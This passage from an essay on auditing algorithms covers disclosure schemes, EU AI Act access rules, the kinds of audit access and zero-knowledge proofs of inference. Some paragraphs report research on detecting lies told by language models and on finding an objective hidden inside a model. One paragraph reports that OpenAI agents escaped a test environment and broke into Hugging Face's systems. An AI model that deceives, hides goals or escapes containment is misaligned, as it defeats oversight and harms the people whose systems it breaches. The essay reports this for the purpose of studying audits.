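The more opaque version was better in all four systems, and this time the independent results were consistent with the seller's. That supports London's case for judging models by their accuracy. But the results varied from place to place, and the new version did worst at the two large specialist centres, whose patients were more complex. Outside tests of the first version had varied even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A good result in one hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model will work well in another.

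Because sepsis is rare, a model with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that developed within the next 12 hours. The measured accuracy may also be too high, because alerts can prompt doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

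Bad test results alone don't remove a model from use. In August 2025, four years after the first study, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the original.

For these tests, the researchers needed the model's score for each patient and a record of who later developed sepsis, but not the model's weights. Hospitals that use the model have both the scores and the records. In the example of the invented lender, only the lender has both the scores and the repayment records. An outside researcher can't check its claim of 95% accuracy unless the lender chooses or is forced to share this data.

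## Disclosing to courts, regulators and auditors only

A bank supervisor could order the invented lender to hand over its scores and repayment records, check the claim of 95% accuracy and publish only the result. Cofone and Strandburg want disclosure rules to work like this in general, with different recipients for different information. They regard publication as the gold standard and would use a smaller audience only for details that rivals could copy or applicants could game. For the lender, the risks look like this:

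| Information | Risk if applicants see it | Risk if rivals see it | Risk if only a court, regulator or auditor sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and data sources | None | Little | None |
| Approval and error rates by group | None | None | None |
| Features | Gaming of those that are cheap to change, such as accounts | Loss of a secret, if the selection is unusual | A leak |
| Weights and cut-off | Gaming | Loss of a secret | A leak |
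| Past loan records | Loss of other borrowers' privacy | Loss of a secret and of privacy | A leak |
| Reasons for one decision | A little gaming | Loss of a secret, if a rival collects enough letters | A leak |

The lender can safely publish only what is harmless in the hands of both applicants and rivals.

### Error rates first

Approval and error rates are harmless to publish, so Cofone and Strandburg's scheme starts with them:

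1. Anyone who uses an algorithm for socially important decisions publishes how often it favours each group and how often it is wrong. Unjustified refusals and unjustified approvals count separately.
2. A regulator or court looks for warning signs. One kind of error may far outnumber the other for no good reason, or the errors may fall differently on different groups.
3. Such a sign creates a presumption that the decision-maker must disclose more.
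4. The decision-maker can rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern.
5. If it can't, it discloses more in stages. The public might see the parts that nobody can game, and an oversight body the rest.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the lender, which would have to explain its own figures. Martell Chubbs, by contrast, had to show that he needed code he had never read.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the lender, and 800 of each would repay.

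| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but refused | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Would default, but approved | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Wrong decisions in total | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The lender can truthfully claim equal accuracy for men and women, yet it turns away creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men. Cofone and Strandburg describe the same pattern in COMPAS. Its overall error rates were similar for black and white defendants, but black defendants were more often wrongly rated likely to reoffend, and white defendants were more often wrongly rated unlikely to.

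The lender might reply that a default costs it far more than a lost customer. That would justify being strict with everyone, but this lender is strict with women and lenient with men. It might also say that it has made few loans to women, so its network's predictions about them are less certain, and the network rejects uncertain applications. Cofone and Strandburg accept that such gaps in the data can be expensive to close, but they don't want the company alone to decide whether the expense is worthwhile. If better data would cost the lender $50,000, a regulator could reasonably reject the excuse and ask for the features. If the regulator then found that the network penalises career breaks, the lender could publish that without inviting gaming, because applicants can't undo a career break.

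If one group repays more often than another, their error rates will usually differ even when a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both. The lender can't defend the gap in its error rates this way, because 80% of each group would repay.

The figures are a weak point because the lender has to estimate how many good applicants it refused. Cofone and Strandburg would make it publish its method, and would treat a missing estimate as a warning sign. Approval rates by group are available in any case. But Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis shows how much a company's choice of method can affect its results, so someone outside the company should check the figures before a regulator relies on them. The scheme also needs thresholds for how large a gap is too large. Cofone and Strandburg leave those to experts and the political process, and companies will argue about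 them.

### An accurate system with a bad purpose

Suppose the lender retrains its network to find people who will pay a lot in late fees without ever defaulting. It approves them and refuses people who pay on time. The network predicts late fees correctly for 97% of men and 97% of women, and neither kind of error is much more common than the other. Cofone and Strandburg consider such an accurate system unlikely to hide a serious problem, so on their view a regulator who sees only these figures has no reason to ask for more.

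Their definition of an error could still let the scheme detect a bad purpose, but only if someone other than the lender defines the right answer. They call a decision wrong if it is wrong from society's point of view, measured against "ideal decision criteria". By that standard, every refusal of a punctual borrower is an error, and the lender's figures are terrible. But the lender calculates the figures from its own test data, which treats the borrowers who paid the most fees as the right ones to approve.

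Cofone and Strandburg include a system's objective among the things a company might have to disclose from the start. But a lender could describe its objective as "identifying valuable customers", and an auditor would have to look at the training data to find out what that meant. Other purposes are objectionable however accurate the system is. Even if a police program predicted perfectly who would attend a protest, its error rates wouldn't help anyone decide whether the police should have it.

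### Secrets in court

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU chose the most restrictive route, in which only the authority or court sees the alleged secret. This in camera review adds very few people who could leak the secret, but the customer, who hasn't seen it, can't tell the judge what to look for.

A confidentiality order, also called a protective order, lets the other side's experts examine a system while keeping its details confidential. Under such an order in New York, a defence expert discovered that the city's DNA program left out some data. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act requires courts to protect secrets by reasonable means such as protective orders, closed hearings and sealed records, so its drafters expected secrets to come up in court. Cofone and Strandburg add that a judge can use the experts' findings to decide whether a wider audience should see more. They suggest that, outside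 court, a union or a public interest group could examine a system on behalf of the people it affects.

### What European regulators may see

Under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities will enforce the rules for high-risk systems. For a bank's credit scoring, the authority will normally be the financial supervisor. According to the current text on the European Commission's page *Article 74*, the authority gets full access to the provider's documentation and training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. It gets the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has found tests and documents insufficient.

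Article 74 doesn't mention weights, which is a strange gap because a neural network's code reveals little without them. An authority can still test the system, but to get the weights it may have to argue that they are part of the documentation or the code.

Officials given this access must keep what they learn secret. Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, they must protect trade secrets, including source code, and request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. They must also secure the data against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it.

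Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objects that the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary". It argues that a regulator has to justify each request, while a company can often obstruct one by calling the information confidential. The wording does put the initial burden of justification on the regulator. But obstruction of requests about high-risk systems is still a prediction, because the rules for credit scoring don't apply until December 2027. There could also be trouble if an authority deletes the lender's records and a complaint arrives three years later.

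Regulators may also become too close to the companies they supervise, which economists call capture. They deal with the same few firms, rely on those firms' engineers to explain the models, and may hope to work for them later. Cofone and Strandburg mention capture as one reason many people oppose a single agency for all algorithms. Secrecy makes capture harder to notice, because nobody else can see what the regulator ignored. Publishing error rates is a partial remedy, because outsiders can then question a regulator that does nothing when, for example, the gap in error rates between men and women stays the same for three years.

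### Queries, weights and documents

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the company lets her use. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to her queries | Compare groups, or change one figure and see whether the decision changes |
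| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as probabilities | See how close each applicant came to approval |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain | Search directly for applicants whom the network misjudges |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Find out what the network learned to predict, and which faults the lender already knew about |

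Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to make the system fail. She can also retrain a language model slightly to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that its developer trained it not to show.

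*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that they work on any type of model, pose less risk to secrets and show how the system actually behaves. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because queries could be the minimum and still not be enough.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much each kind of access adds to an audit. They trained small neural networks as auditors, varying how many queries the networks could make and how much access they had to the audited model's internals.

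Queries were nearly sufficient for measuring the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. On 1,650 small models, making more queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditing network was large enough. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. To compare error rates between the groups, an auditor of the lender would also need to know who repaid.

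Cheating was much harder to detect. In this experiment, a dishonest company answered some queries with the model's output for a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50, however many queries she made. Full access to the internal layers raised the AUC to about 0.69 on average. A lender could therefore deceive a regulator who saw only its decisions by running a fairer set of figures through its network during an audit.

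The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal activity, the average AUC was 0.90. With access to one internal layer, it was 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to more layers added almost nothing. But the detectors were trained on models instructed to lie. On other kinds of lies, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data.

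These results support Casper and colleagues on deception and their critics on discrimination. The models in the first two tasks had only five inputs, so the exact figures won't apply to commercial systems. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which one team of auditors had a model's weights and training data and another could only query it. The first team found an objective that the builders had hidden in the model, and the second did not.

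Access to documents and staff matters most when the question is about the company's conduct. Querying a lender's network, for example, cannot reveal whether the lender's managers knew that it was turning away good applicants. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of the leading AI developers should see governance records and interview employees as well as examine models. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, and is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They say that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

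OpenAI gave outside investigators only limited access in 2026, after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

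### Secure rooms and remote access

An auditor can use a model's weights without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets her run almost any analysis on the developer's computers but not download the model. She could also develop her tests on a mock model and then submit them for the developer to run on the real one. This protects the secret best, but it gives the developer control over the results. Alternatively, she could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

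None of these is completely safe. Some internal values are enough to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues would let a developer object to a particular request and have someone else rule on it. They argue that contracts and professional rules can reduce the risk from auditors to about the level of the risk from employees, whom rivals regularly try to recruit. This is plausible for a copy of the weights but less reassuring for ideas, because an auditor who visits several competitors in a year can't forget what she learned at the earlier ones.

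### Illinois makes audits compulsory

In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that California and New York impose similar safety duties but don't require an audit. The audit requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million, so it wouldn't affect the invented lender.

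The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published to comply, along with any other material she reasonably needs. The developer may require her to read this material on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. Her report must describe her methods and the kind of information she saw, which helps readers judge how far to rely on her conclusions. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

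The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the model. The developer writes the safety framework it must follow, so it could pass the audit by keeping modest promises. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds as the public one. Another provision exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law covers.

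### Auditors who depend on the company

The Illinois law forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Illinois plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, and a state could use similar fees to pay auditors and assign them to developers itself.

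Voluntary audits have the same problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of research organisations, calls on all leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. It says these evaluators should control their own reports and accept no reward that depends on what they find. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) replies that the forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), finds that the forum's detailed rules overlook recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers.

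Ties like these don't show that any evaluation was biased, and people who understand the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer, because evaluators who need a company's invitation know that they may not be invited back after a harsh report, and rules about shares or salaries don't remove that risk.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised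 in September.

The public can't check an audit that relies on confidential material, but it can at least ask who paid for the audit, what the auditor was allowed to see and who edited the report, since these aren't trade secrets.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender could use one like this:

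1. It publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the network's 10,601 numbers. The string doesn't reveal the numbers, and the lender can't later find different numbers that match it.
2. It runs the network on an applicant's figures and sends her the decision with a proof.
3. She, or a program acting for her, checks the proof against the commitment, her figures and the decision.

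Many such systems turn the calculation into an equation between two polynomials that are identical only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and the checker compares the polynomials at one of 2⁶¹ points, chosen at random, a false calculation has less than one chance in a trillion of passing. Random numbers mixed into the proof hide the weights.

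*NanoZK* (2026) applies the idea to language models one layer at a time. The developer commits to the values passed between layers and proves each layer's calculation separately, which lets many computers share the work. The checker confirms that the proofs for adjacent layers use the same values and that the weights belong to the model the developer announced.

A regulator could audit the committed network in a secure room and publish the network's commitment. Every later applicant could then check that her refusal came from the audited network rather than a cheaper or harsher one. The regulator could also send the lender 1,000 past applications, demand a proof with each answer, and count the mistakes. The proofs would prevent the lender from substituting a different applicant's result, which Goyal and colleagues' auditors could not detect from decisions alone.

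The obstacle for large models is computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a leading system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. Language models repeat their calculation for every token they write, and *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a somewhat larger model. The lender's network has about 660,000 times fewer weights than Llama-2-7B and makes one calculation per applicant, so proving its calculation would probably take very little time.

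*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a much faster method that produces and checks a proof in milliseconds. It relies on assumptions about how neural networks behave instead of cryptographic ones. It also shows the checker some of the network's internal values, so a company with valuable weights might reasonably hesitate to use it.

Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation. It doesn't show that the applicant's income was recorded correctly, that the regulator's 1,000 applications resemble next year's, or that the network's decisions are fair. The lender could also prove one network's answers to the regulator and use a different one for real decisions, unless every refusal has to come with a proof. Researchers are extending the method to training so that a developer could prove which committed data produced a model, as in *zkLLMPoT*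 (2026). An auditor would still have to look at the data to discover that the lender had trained its network on late fees.
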